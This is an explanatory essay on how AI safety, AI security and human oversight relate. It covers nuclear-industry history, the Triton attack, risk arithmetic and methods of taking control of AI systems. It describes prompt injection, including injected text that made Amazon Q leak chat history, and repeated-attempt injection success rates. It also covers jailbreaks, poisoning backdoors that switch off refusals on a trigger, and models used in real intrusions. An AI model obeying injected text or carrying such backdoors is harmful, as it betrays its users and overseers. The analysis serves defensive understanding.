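# AI security, AI safety and human oversight: how far each depends on the others

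## What do safety, security and human oversight mean for an AI system?

AI safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from an AI system to people and their surroundings. AI security is the protection of an AI system, its data and the computers it runs on against deliberate interference. Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. A self-driving car that brakes too late for a pedestrian is a safety problem, and a stranger who takes over its steering remotely is a security problem. An operator who watches the car from a control room and can stop it exercises oversight.

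In 2023 a group of national cyber agencies called cyber security a "necessary precondition" for the safety, resilience, privacy, fairness, efficacy and reliability of AI systems. Whether they were right depends partly on facts about attacks and defences and partly on what the words mean, which is unsettled. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, some people use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from cyber threats, while others use it to mean the consequences of advanced AI for national security. The network equipment company Cisco (2025) includes accountability in its definition of AI security, alongside the traditional principles of cyber security.

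### How the two disciplines grew apart

Engineers separated safety from security long before anyone applied the words to AI, for example in nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines nuclear safety as proper operation and the prevention or mitigation of accidents, to protect people and the environment from undue radiation. Its definition of nuclear security covers theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and other malicious acts. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) gives both definitions and describes the events that each discipline prepares for. Safety planning covers earthquakes, broken pipes and human mistakes, while security planning covers intelligent opponents who try to get around the defences.

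Nuclear safety and nuclear security developed on different timetables, as two expert groups recount in the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023). Security began with the fear that someone would steal highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the first international guidance on physical protection appeared in March 1972. Governments treated safety as a national matter until the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive material across borders. They then agreed on four safety conventions by 1997, the first two in less than a year. A convention on protecting nuclear material entered into force in 1987, but much of the security framework came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the IAEA started its series of security guidance only in 2006. In 2009 a joint task force outlined a merger of the safety and security series. The merger had not happened by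 2023, when the two expert groups asked for a common glossary because the disciplines used the same terms differently.

Safety and security staff also developed different working habits. Security staff often come from the military or the police, and they restrict information because a list of weaknesses helps an attacker. Safety staff share accounts of their failures so that other plants can avoid repeating them. Safety analysts can often estimate how likely a fault is, which is much harder to do for sabotage. The IAEA also describes equipment that serves both purposes, such as the containment structure, which prevents radiation from escaping and also blocks attackers. But a barrier that delays intruders can also delay the crew responding to an accident and the workers trying to leave.

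AI research repeated the split. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. An influential 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues framed AI safety mainly as preventing accidents in machine learning. The US National Science Foundation excluded work on securing systems against adversaries from a programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against adversarial attacks under a separate programme. In a 2023 technical report on a large language model by Touvron and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of the five concerned the security of the model.

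Security research shows the same separation. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues analysed 415 documents for the British government in *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*. They counted only risks with malicious intent and a willing attacker, and excluded safety, reliability and bias. All this evidence is about funding rules and vocabulary; neither group measured how often researchers in one field read or cite work from the other.

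Still, a risk can fall between the two. Qi and colleagues give the example of medical devices. American regulators already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cyber security, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. Translation adds another difficulty, because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for safety and security. Negotiators who agree to cooperate on "AI safety" may therefore mean different things. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate Chinese terms for safety and security in computer science and engineering.

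### Two ways to draw the line

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety work prevents harm that a system might do to the world, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* credits Bloomfield and Rushby with a shorter version, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. On this view, whether a harm counts as a safety failure does not depend on its cause. If a car runs over a pedestrian, that is a safety failure whether the brakes wore out or somebody tampered with them.

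The other way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as remaining resilient against *intentional* attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which Bob can recompute to find out whether noise has garbled the text. The checksum is no use against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message, because she can compute a new checksum for her version. To guard against this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) has since adopted these definitions.

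Intent matters because it affects how often a fault occurs. Qi and colleagues point out that an accident might trigger a certain fault one time in a million, while an attacker who controls the route to that fault can trigger it every time. Safety researchers therefore tend to minimise a model's average loss over the situations they expect it to meet. Loss is a numerical measure of how far the model's output is from what they want. Security researchers minimise the largest loss that an attacker can cause. These two aims can conflict, since training a model to withstand the worst inputs sometimes makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. They also lead to different judgements of the same safeguard. One successful attack often discredits a defence among security researchers, even if it still prevents most accidental harm.

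A single safeguard often serves both safety and security. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examines requirements for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions over many steps. Whether a constraint on an agent counts as safety or security depends on the source of risk someone has in mind, not on the constraint's wording. For example, a rule against paying unapproved accounts guards against both the agent's own errors and fraudsters.

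Some authors treat one field as part of the other. Security analysts work from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what needs protection. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can often include the threat model. Qi and colleagues cite a security writer, Thacker, who takes the opposite view, that AI security includes AI safety.

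### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually divide what they protect into three properties, and Qi and colleagues carry all of them over to AI.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read restricted information. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have recovered large chunks of it word for word, even from commercial chatbots.

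Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its data without permission. In data poisoning, an attacker plants doctored examples in the training data. This can give the model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Availability means people with permission can use the system when they need it. Researchers have designed inputs, called sponge examples, that maximize a model's energy use and response time. An attacker who sends enough of them can slow or stop the service for everyone else.

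A failure of any of these properties is a security failure even if nobody comes to harm. That is one reason a count of successful attacks is a poor measure of how unsafe a system is.

### Access, control and misuse

Unauthorised access means reading or using a system, a model or data without permission, while unauthorised control means determining, without permission, what a system does. For example, an attacker who copies a hospital's chatbot logs has gained access to data but no control over the chatbot.

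An attacker can also control a system without breaking into it, and AI agents have made this a practical worry. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows the text as an instruction. Everything the agent reads therefore becomes part of its attack surface, the points at which an attacker could enter or influence the system. Control can then lead to access. Qi and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration by Rehberger in which injected text made Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce web links. Clicking on one sent the user's chat history to the attacker's server.

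OpenAI pays outsiders who report faults, and in March 2026 it added a public "safety" programme to its existing "security" one (OpenAI, 2026). The safety programme covers attacks in which an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent in at least half of attempts, while the security programme covers faults that let a user reach features or data beyond their permissions. OpenAI thus treats a form of unauthorised control as a safety issue, whereas Lin and colleagues use prompt injection as a prime example of a security problem. The company's two teams may pass reports to each other, so the labels probably reflect who handles a fault more than any theory of what the fault is.

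Misuse by a permitted user differs from both. A subscriber who logs in with their own password and asks for help with a fraud has not broken in, and may not have changed how the system works. They are using their privileges (what the system permits them to do) for a purpose the provider forbids. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature that the company wants to keep. The remedy for an abuse risk is therefore to limit exploitation at scale. Vassilev, in a presentation on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and treats misuse of generative AI as a separate goal, in which someone deliberately circumvents restrictions that the system's owner has imposed.

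### Four cases

| Case | Line by direction of harm | Line by intent | What the person gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks a car and crashes it | Security failure, then safety failure | Security failure; on a strict reading, no safety failure | Unauthorised control |
| A medical model has strong protection against intruders but is biased | Safety failure | Safety failure | Nothing; there is no attacker |
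| A customer talks a chatbot out of its rules | Security failure; also a safety failure if the answer does harm | Security failure if the customer meant to break the rules | Disputed |
| A thief copies a model and never runs it | Security failure | Security failure | Unauthorised access |

The definitions lead to the same conclusion about a thief who copies a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The copy has harmed nobody while it sits unused, but the owner can no longer decide what happens to it.

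The two lines also agree about the biased medical model, but only because of how the bias arose. If someone had poisoned the training data to skew the diagnoses, patients would have received the same wrong answers. Under the line by direction, this would still be a safety failure, caused by a security failure. Under the line by intent, it would be a security failure instead, and a doctor could not tell from the output which kind of failure it was.

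The two ways of drawing the line give different results for the hijacked car. A deliberate crash is not an unintended outcome, so under Lin and colleagues' own definition it should count only as a security failure. Yet they describe the hijacking as a security breach and the resulting crash as a "safety failure". Their wording would be consistent if "unintended" meant unintended by the car's maker, but safety would then cover deliberate attacks too, and little difference would remain between the two ways of drawing the line.

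If safety excludes deliberate harm, an attack cannot in itself make a system unsafe, and the cyber agencies' claim about safety is false almost by definition. If safety covers harm from any cause, a system that an attacker can easily turn against people is not safe, and the open questions are how often that happens and what else safety requires. The broader meaning is better for judging the claim, and it fits what the pedestrian cares about. Qi and colleagues use this meaning but are more cautious than the agencies. They write that security is "oftentimes" a precondition for safety, because a compromised system can cause harm but need not.

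### Talking a model out of its rules

The chatbot customer is the hardest case. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, but people have found many ways to word a request so that the model complies anyway. This is usually called jailbreaking. Critics of jailbreaking research say its results are mostly harmless because a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are naive and impractical.

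Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a part of the system that needs protecting. If a user can break it at will, its integrity has failed, regardless of how useful the resulting answer is. They also argue that models are becoming more capable, so a developer who waits for a jailbreak to cause serious damage before studying the weakness will have started late.

Companies that pay for bug reports have mostly taken another view. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says its programme excluded jailbreaks because they typically affect only the user's own session, new ones are hard to tell from duplicates, and any given model may have infinitely many, which could make full mitigation impossible. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme. For example, a report is ineligible if the model merely uses rude language or repeats what a search engine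 would find. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's later AI programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, although the company still encourages researchers to report them.

Most of Google's reasons concern running a reward scheme, and they would hold even if jailbreaks were the most serious kind of security failure. Google acknowledges that jailbreaks have real negative effects. Its point about the user's own session carries more weight because it concerns who is harmed. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into swearing at them harms no one else. The point fails when the forbidden answer can hurt other people, and OpenAI seems to accept this, since it runs private campaigns in which researchers look for ways around its models' restrictions on biological risks. The point also fails if the chatbot can act, for example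 by issuing refunds from a shop's account. The customer has permission to talk to the system but not to decide what it pays out, so using a jailbreak to get a refund is unauthorised control.

Qi and colleagues concede that there is a grey area between attack and ordinary use, because casual users sometimes give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. They mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. The grey area makes a definition based on intent awkward to apply, because classifying the result requires deciding what such users meant, even though the guardrail has failed either way.

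### Oversight and use

A user wants something from an AI system, such as a translation, a diagnosis or a ride home. An overseer is responsible for noticing when the system is going wrong and intervening. The passenger in a driverless taxi is a user, and the operator who can stop the taxi remotely is an overseer. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's answer can close the window, but this doesn't change how the chatbot answers the next customer.

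One person can be both a user and an overseer of an AI system. A doctor who consults a diagnostic model is a user, and if the hospital also makes her responsible for rejecting its bad suggestions, she is an overseer too. The roles still conflict, because a user benefits from accepting a quick answer, while an overseer has to spend time questioning it. Qi and colleagues mention lawyers who cited nonexistent court cases generated by ChatGPT. The lawyers were users, and nobody responsible for checking the output caught the error in time.

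Human oversight works only if the overseer has causal power over the system, epistemic access to what it is doing, self-control and fitting intentions. It also depends partly on security, because an attacker who gains unauthorised control may be able to override the overseer's authorised control or cut it off. Lin and colleagues note that emergency shutdown mechanisms, which are safety devices, themselves need protection from tampering. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions can leave an overseer in much the same position without an outside attacker.

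## Can an AI system be safe if it is not secure?

The introduction to *Guidelines for secure AI system development* calls cyber security a "necessary precondition" for AI safety. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued the guidelines in November 2023 with its American counterpart, CISA, and 21 partner bodies, including the FBI and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Singapore. The publishers came from 18 countries, and the contributors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

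The introduction gives no argument for the sentence. Most of the document is practical advice for companies that provide AI systems, and parts of it fit badly with a strict reading of the sentence. The agencies accept that attackers differ in skill and method, and they ask providers to weigh the guidelines against their own uses and threats. In the guidelines, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, they also tell providers to plan for the "inevitability of security incidents". If every AI system will suffer some breach, and a breached system cannot be safe, then no AI system is safe. The agencies presumably meant that a system needs enough security to be safe, and that how much is enough depends on the system.

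### An older slogan from safety engineering

Engineers who work on railways, power stations and medical devices reached a similar view ten years earlier. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud wrote in *Security-Informed Safety* (2013) that stakeholders were beginning to argue that "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Designers had often assumed that nobody could attack a safety system because its software was custom-made or because an "air gap" separated it from outside networks. The three argued that by 2013 safety systems ran on mass-market hardware and software, exchanged data over ordinary networks, and often had no real air gap.

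Their method starts from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Military systems, railways, nuclear plants and the offshore oil industry all need one. Bloomfield and colleagues outlined a case for a device such as an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's bloodstream. They then asked how each claim changes once somebody may be trying to interfere. The hazards stay the same, because an overdose does the same harm whether it is accidental or deliberate. But engineers can no longer assume that a hazard is as rare as its natural causes.

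| Claim in the original safety case | What the possibility of attack adds |
|---|---|
| The device does its job | A statement of who might attack and with what resources; new claims that the device keeps its secrets and does not help anyone attack it or other systems |
| It will go on doing its job | Plans for malicious events as well as breakdowns, and for defences that weaken as attackers improve |
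| Its settings are correct | Independent checks, and tighter control over who can change the settings |
| The supplier delivers the same device that evaluators tested | The same claim, but with much more weight on it |
| Engineers have dealt with its weaknesses | The chance that a software tool inserts malicious code or deliberately leaves a fault out of its report |

The last row is the most difficult for a safety engineer, because an attacker who corrupts the testing tools makes a device look better than it is. The second row means that a hospital may have to replace a working pump because its defences have become too weak.

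Bloomfield and colleagues worked through an outline and did not run a trial, so their paper cannot show that devices built this way injure fewer people. They also expected it to be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the test British law applies to safety risks.

The method also works on machine learning. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher applied it to a self-driving test vehicle, examining the data that flows into and out of components such as object detection. For each flow, they asked what could go wrong and included malicious acts among the possible causes. For example, they listed both a hardware fault and an attack as possible causes of too many emergency stops. They assumed attackers would be skilled, since anyone can buy a production car and practise on it. The test vehicle was not built to automotive standards, so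 its weaknesses are poor evidence about cars on sale.

### The argument, premise by premise

The slogan condenses an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's safety rests on certain functions working.
2. An attacker can disable those functions or redirect them.
3. Someone is able and willing to do so.
4. So the system is safe only if it is secure.

The first premise is plainly true of a car, which needs working brakes to be safe. It is less obviously true of a museum exhibit in which a model guesses whether a visitor has drawn a cat or a dog. Visitors are safe even if every guess is wrong, and an attacker who controlled the guesses could only make them wrong.

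This holds only if the rest of the machine is as harmless as the model, even under an attacker's control. If the exhibit shares a network with the ticket office, an intruder might reach the payment system through the exhibit. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, note that an attack can also give a system abilities its designers never intended, for example if somebody plugs in a USB device that opens a wireless connection to the outside world.

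To test the second premise, suppose a model controls a furnace and has no connection to any network. A remote attacker has no direct route to it, but isolation has failed before. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, crossed air gaps on removable drives and reportedly damaged Iranian centrifuges. An employee with a grudge can also walk up to the controls, and someone may have tampered with the model before it arrived.

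Even if the isolation holds, the furnace is a weak counterexample, because keeping a system off the network is itself a security measure. The furnace stops being secure when somebody connects it. A better counterexample is a safeguard that software cannot control, such as a mechanical relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the computer is doing. Jeffries and colleagues recommend such valves, along with dikes to contain hazardous material and safety circuits built from relays, which are harder to attack. A plant with enough of these safeguards could be fairly safe even if its computers were easy to break into.

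Attackers can also turn a safety function against the people it protects. Many trains and power plants stop when something goes wrong, and *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) points out that this makes them relatively easy to put out of service. The self-driving test vehicle had the same weakness, because false data could make it brake in the middle of a junction.

The third premise depends on whether anyone is willing and able to attack the system. A small farm's frost-warning model may have no enemies, in which case its weak password harms nobody. Even for industrial plants, attackers with the necessary skill have been scarce. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), wanting to destroy a plant is common, but learning how takes years in the industry. One piece of malware it describes could spread by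 USB, but its author had never written the function that opens a valve.

That shortage of skill may not last. An unidentified attacker breached nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, using Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. One intrusion was at Monterrey's water utility. Some groups already have the skill. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes attacks that day on 30 renewable energy facilities and a large heat and power plant in Poland. The plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

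A system can suffer an attack even if nobody wants to harm it. StJohn-Green and Wetherill give the example of ransomware (malware that locks files so that attackers can demand payment) that was meant for office computers but spreads to the machines that run a plant. The security company Dragos tracked 119 ransomware groups that affected more than 3,300 industrial organisations, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*.

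The motive to attack an AI system can also grow as more depends on it. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, explain that safety engineers usually calculate risk as likelihood times consequence and treat the two as independent. With an attacker they are linked, because a bigger possible disaster or ransom is a stronger reason to attack. The assumption that nobody wants to attack a system may be true now, but it becomes less dependable as the system takes on more important work.

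Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The premises imply that attacks add some risk, but safety means the absence of *unacceptable* harm, so the argument also needs the premise that the added risk is too large to accept. An insecure safeguard can also still do some good. Qi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made an image classifier considerably more robust to ordinary image corruption.

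### The Triton attack

All three premises held at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. The plant had a safety instrumented system, a set of specialised controllers that shut a process down when conditions become dangerous. ICS-CERT's *HatMan*, an American government analysis, explains that such controllers often have several main processors and can diagnose their own faults. They were conventional industrial computers without AI, but their only job was to keep people safe, so the attack on them was an unusually direct test of the slogan.

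The attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They moved from there to the plant's network and then to the controllers, where they installed malware now called Triton. It altered the controllers' software in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Jeffries and colleagues say that the owner had not properly separated the safety network from the rest and had left the controllers open to reprogramming. They describe Triton as the first publicly reported malware aimed at a safety instrumented system.

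The attackers' aim is less certain. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* covers the indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, among others. Prosecutors allege that the attackers designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal, but an indictment is only an accusation. An earlier account, ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage*, suggests that the attackers could already trigger a shutdown and were still developing a way to cause physical damage.

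The malware caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. The security firm FireEye found that a check comparing the code on the controllers' redundant processors had failed. The FBI attributes the shutdowns to bugs in the malware. The company lost production and money, but the attack caused no physical damage. The plant's usual safety support team did not at first recognise the failures as an attack, and the owner called in security specialists only after the failures recurred.

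After the August shutdown, the attackers got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. According to CERT-EU (2019), FireEye reported in April 2019 that the same group had also entered the network of a second critical facility, where it had allegedly spent almost a year before reaching an engineering workstation for the safety system.

Triton is strong evidence that attackers will target the functions that safety depends on. It is weaker evidence that an insecure plant always ends in disaster, since this plant was badly secured and still shut down safely. A feature that engineers had added to catch faults also caught the attack, but only because the attackers had made a mistake, and engineers could not have relied on that mistake in a safety case. Researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware can do what it was designed to do.

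### Why backup safeguards fail together

Safety engineers rarely trust a single safeguard. If one safeguard fails once in 1,000 times, and a second fails equally often for unrelated reasons, both fail together only once in a million times. This is why they fit two alarms, or an alarm and an automatic shut-off.

According to StJohn-Green and Wetherill, safety calculations usually assume that component failures are random, independent and generally understood, that the system does not change much over time, and that the people who work with it are honest. An attacker can violate all of these assumptions at once. For example, an intruder might command pumps to surge while making sensors misread, a combination that would hardly ever arise by chance.

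Now suppose that an intruder with one stolen password can switch off both safeguards, and that there is a one in 100 chance that this has happened. Both safeguards then fail together on at least one in 100 occasions, 10,000 times as often as in the original calculation. Adding a third safeguard behind the same password would not help, because the intruder could switch that off too.

The standard remedy for shared faults is to use safeguards of different designs, often from different makers. This diversity also helps against attackers, who may need a separate method for each design. But Menon and Vidalis warn that a targeted threat can undermine the protection, and that each extra supplier gives attackers another place to attack. An AI system that relies on a second model to check the first has a similar problem if both read the same doctored document.

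Engineers use fault trees to trace how combinations of component failures can lead to a disaster. The security version is an attack tree. StJohn-Green and Wetherill argue that nobody can show an attack tree to be complete, because it contains only the attacks its authors could imagine. It is still useful for finding shared weaknesses such as the password, but finding none does not show that the safeguards are independent.

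### Three meanings of "necessary"

The agencies' phrase could mean that an insecure system logically cannot be safe, that poor security limits how safe a system can get, or that nobody can know a system is safe without knowing about its security. People who repeat the phrase rarely say which they mean, and the evidence for each claim is different.

Security is not logically necessary for safety. If the museum exhibit is cut off from everything valuable, its software can have many vulnerabilities and visitors will still be safe. The exhibit is safe even if we define a safe system as one that no attacker could use to cause harm. Qi and colleagues' more modest claim, that security is "oftentimes" a precondition for safety, is accurate.

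**Necessary as a limit on safety.** Here the claim becomes one about quantities. The yearly risk of harm is roughly the risk of an accident plus the risk from attack:

total risk ≈ accident risk + (chance of compromise × chance of harm once compromised)

A hypothetical AI system has a 0.0001 (one in 10,000) chance of causing harm by accident each year. It also has a 0.01 chance of being compromised each year, and a compromise has a 0.5 chance of leading to harm. The yearly risk of harm from an attack is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which brings the total risk to about 0.0051. (Adding the two risks counts years with both kinds of harm twice, but the error is tiny.) The total is about 51 times the risk that an analysis of accidents alone would give.

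| Invented case | Accident risk | Chance of compromise | Chance of harm once compromised | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0051 |
| No accidents at all | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| Compromise ten times rarer | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| Harm after compromise fifty times less likely | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Nobody attacks | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
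| Poor accident prevention | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0250 |

In the starting case, eliminating every accident would cut the total by only 2 per cent, while making compromise ten times rarer would cut it by almost 90 per cent. For a system like this, the agencies are right in practice.

But short of having no attackers, the largest improvement to the starting case comes from limiting the harm a compromised system can do, even though this does not prevent break-ins. A relief valve, or a strict limit on how much money an AI agent can spend, can make a compromised system much less harmful. The attack risk then falls to the same level as the accident risk. Weak security reduces safety only to the extent that a compromised system can hurt people, and engineers can often reduce the harm it can do. They have less room to do so when the AI system's usefulness depends on its power to act.

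The chance of compromise is the least certain number in the calculation. Menon and Vidalis say that security assessors typically do not quantify factors such as an attacker's motivation. If the chance for the invented system is known only to lie between 0.0001 and 0.1, the total risk could be anything from 0.00015 to about 0.05, a more than 300-fold range. An engineer who cannot narrow that range has no grounds for calling the system safe, even if it is.

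Netkachova and Bloomfield call a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the effect of security. Past experience is a poor substitute for that analysis because a breach can continue for a long time without visible signs, while an accident is usually obvious at once. SecureWorld reports that fewer than 10 per cent of industrial control networks have monitoring in place. In 2025, 30 per cent of Dragos's investigations began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. A year without known incidents on an unmonitored network is therefore weak evidence of safety.

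The same difficulty arises with AI models, because evaluators test one copy and the public uses another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise developers to publish a cryptographic fingerprint or signature for each model file, so that others can check that they have the same file. This check supports the claim in Bloomfield and colleagues' outline that the supplier delivers what the evaluators tested. It does not rule out tampering before the developer created the fingerprint or signature, such as poisoning of the training data.

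Analysing security closely can also show that a fear is exaggerated. In 2013 Hugo Teso, a security researcher, used a flight simulator to support his claim that an Android phone could hijack an aeroplane. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a proper safety case would have involved checking whether the simulation was realistic, and would have helped to show that the attack could not work on certified flight systems.

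Knowing that a system is safe therefore requires good evidence either that it is secure or that a compromised version could do little harm. The museum can have evidence that its exhibit would do little harm, but the operator of a driverless taxi cannot have such evidence for the taxi. The agencies' claim is strongest for systems like the taxi.

### Secure systems that hurt people

Security is necessary for safety, but it clearly isn't sufficient. In the last row of the table, removing every attacker would leave a yearly risk of 0.02, four-fifths of the total.

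Control Global's *Secure-by-design is not the same as safe-by-design* describes a real case in which an iPhone app that controlled an insulin pump over Bluetooth repeatedly crashed and was automatically restarted by the phone's operating system. The constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until it shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By 15 April 2024 there were 224 reported injuries. According to the blog, the manufacturer had tested the product's cyber security and the system was secure.

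In another of the blog's cases, a heart pump could hold an old "stop" command in its queue without an alarm. Connecting a controller could then stop the pump while it was keeping blood moving. Two people were injured. The blog classes both cases as control system "cyber incidents", a term it uses for both accidental and malicious failures. Under the definitions used here, they are safety failures, and better protection against intruders would not have prevented them.

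Safety flaws can also weaken security. StJohn-Green and Wetherill give the example of a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it expects and the excess overwrites an unrelated part of its memory. The cause can be an innocent misunderstanding between two designers, but an attacker who discovers the flaw can exploit it. Menon and Vidalis say more generally that software whose behaviour is undefined in some circumstances is more likely to be insecure, and mention a flaw of this kind that left mobile phones open to attack. A driving model that misreads a rare pattern on the road is likewise both unsafe and insecure, because anyone who knows about the pattern can paint it on a busy street.

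## How do attackers take control of AI systems, and how well do defences hold?

A system is reliable if it does what is required, over time, under stated conditions. A driving model that handles 99.99 per cent of test scenes correctly may be very reliable in ordinary traffic, but that score is almost no help in predicting how it will perform against someone who knows a pattern it misreads.

An average also hides what happens when an attacker tries more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes tests of an Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. With ten attempts the attacker's success rate rose to 33.6 per cent, and with 100 attempts to 63 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would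 be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.047, this gives about 38 per cent after ten attempts and more than 99 per cent after 100. The measured figures are lower, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy tasks succeed within the first few attempts, and further attempts on the remaining tasks succeed less often. An attacker who can choose a target will pick an easy one, and so will have a better than average chance of success from the first attempt.

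Attackers can take control of an AI system by changing what the model learns, breaking into the software and accounts around it, or changing what it reads while it runs.

### Changing what a model learns

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant doctored documents there to try to give a future model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger in the input. If this works, the attacker can use the trigger on any copy of the model at any time, without ever having broken into the developer's computers. The operator probably wouldn't notice, because tests that leave out the trigger cannot reveal the backdoor.

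Earlier research assumed that a poisoner controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as the 0.1 per cent in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the rest on either half or twice that amount. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each consisting of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

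With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

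Souly and colleagues also tested a more serious backdoor, which removes a safeguard instead of producing gibberish. They further trained a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's service that let customers train the model on their own data.

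These were laboratory experiments, and the team says they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Developers normally train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives this, and earlier studies disagree on whether it does. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. It may also take more documents to teach an agent to misbehave in one particular situation than to teach a model to write gibberish. Attackers also cannot be certain that their documents will end up in a training set, although Carlini and colleagues, whom the team cites, estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

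The experiments undermine the idea that a large training set is protected by its size. They leave the defender with one advantage. The poisoner has to act first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model using methods the poisoner did not foresee. This helps most against backdoors. It helps less against poisoning meant to bias a model's decisions about a group of people, which may need no trigger and can look like an ordinary flaw in the data.

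### Entering the software and accounts around the model

A model is a large file that ordinary programs load on ordinary servers, and people manage those servers through accounts with passwords. Someone with an administrator's password can take control of the system without tricking the model. They can rewrite the model's standing instructions, swap it for another model, switch off the filters that check its output, or send commands directly to the tools it uses. They may also be able to copy the weights.

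This route gives the attacker the most complete control but leaves the most familiar traces, such as logins at odd hours, altered files and unexplained network traffic. An operator will notice them only if somebody records and reads them.

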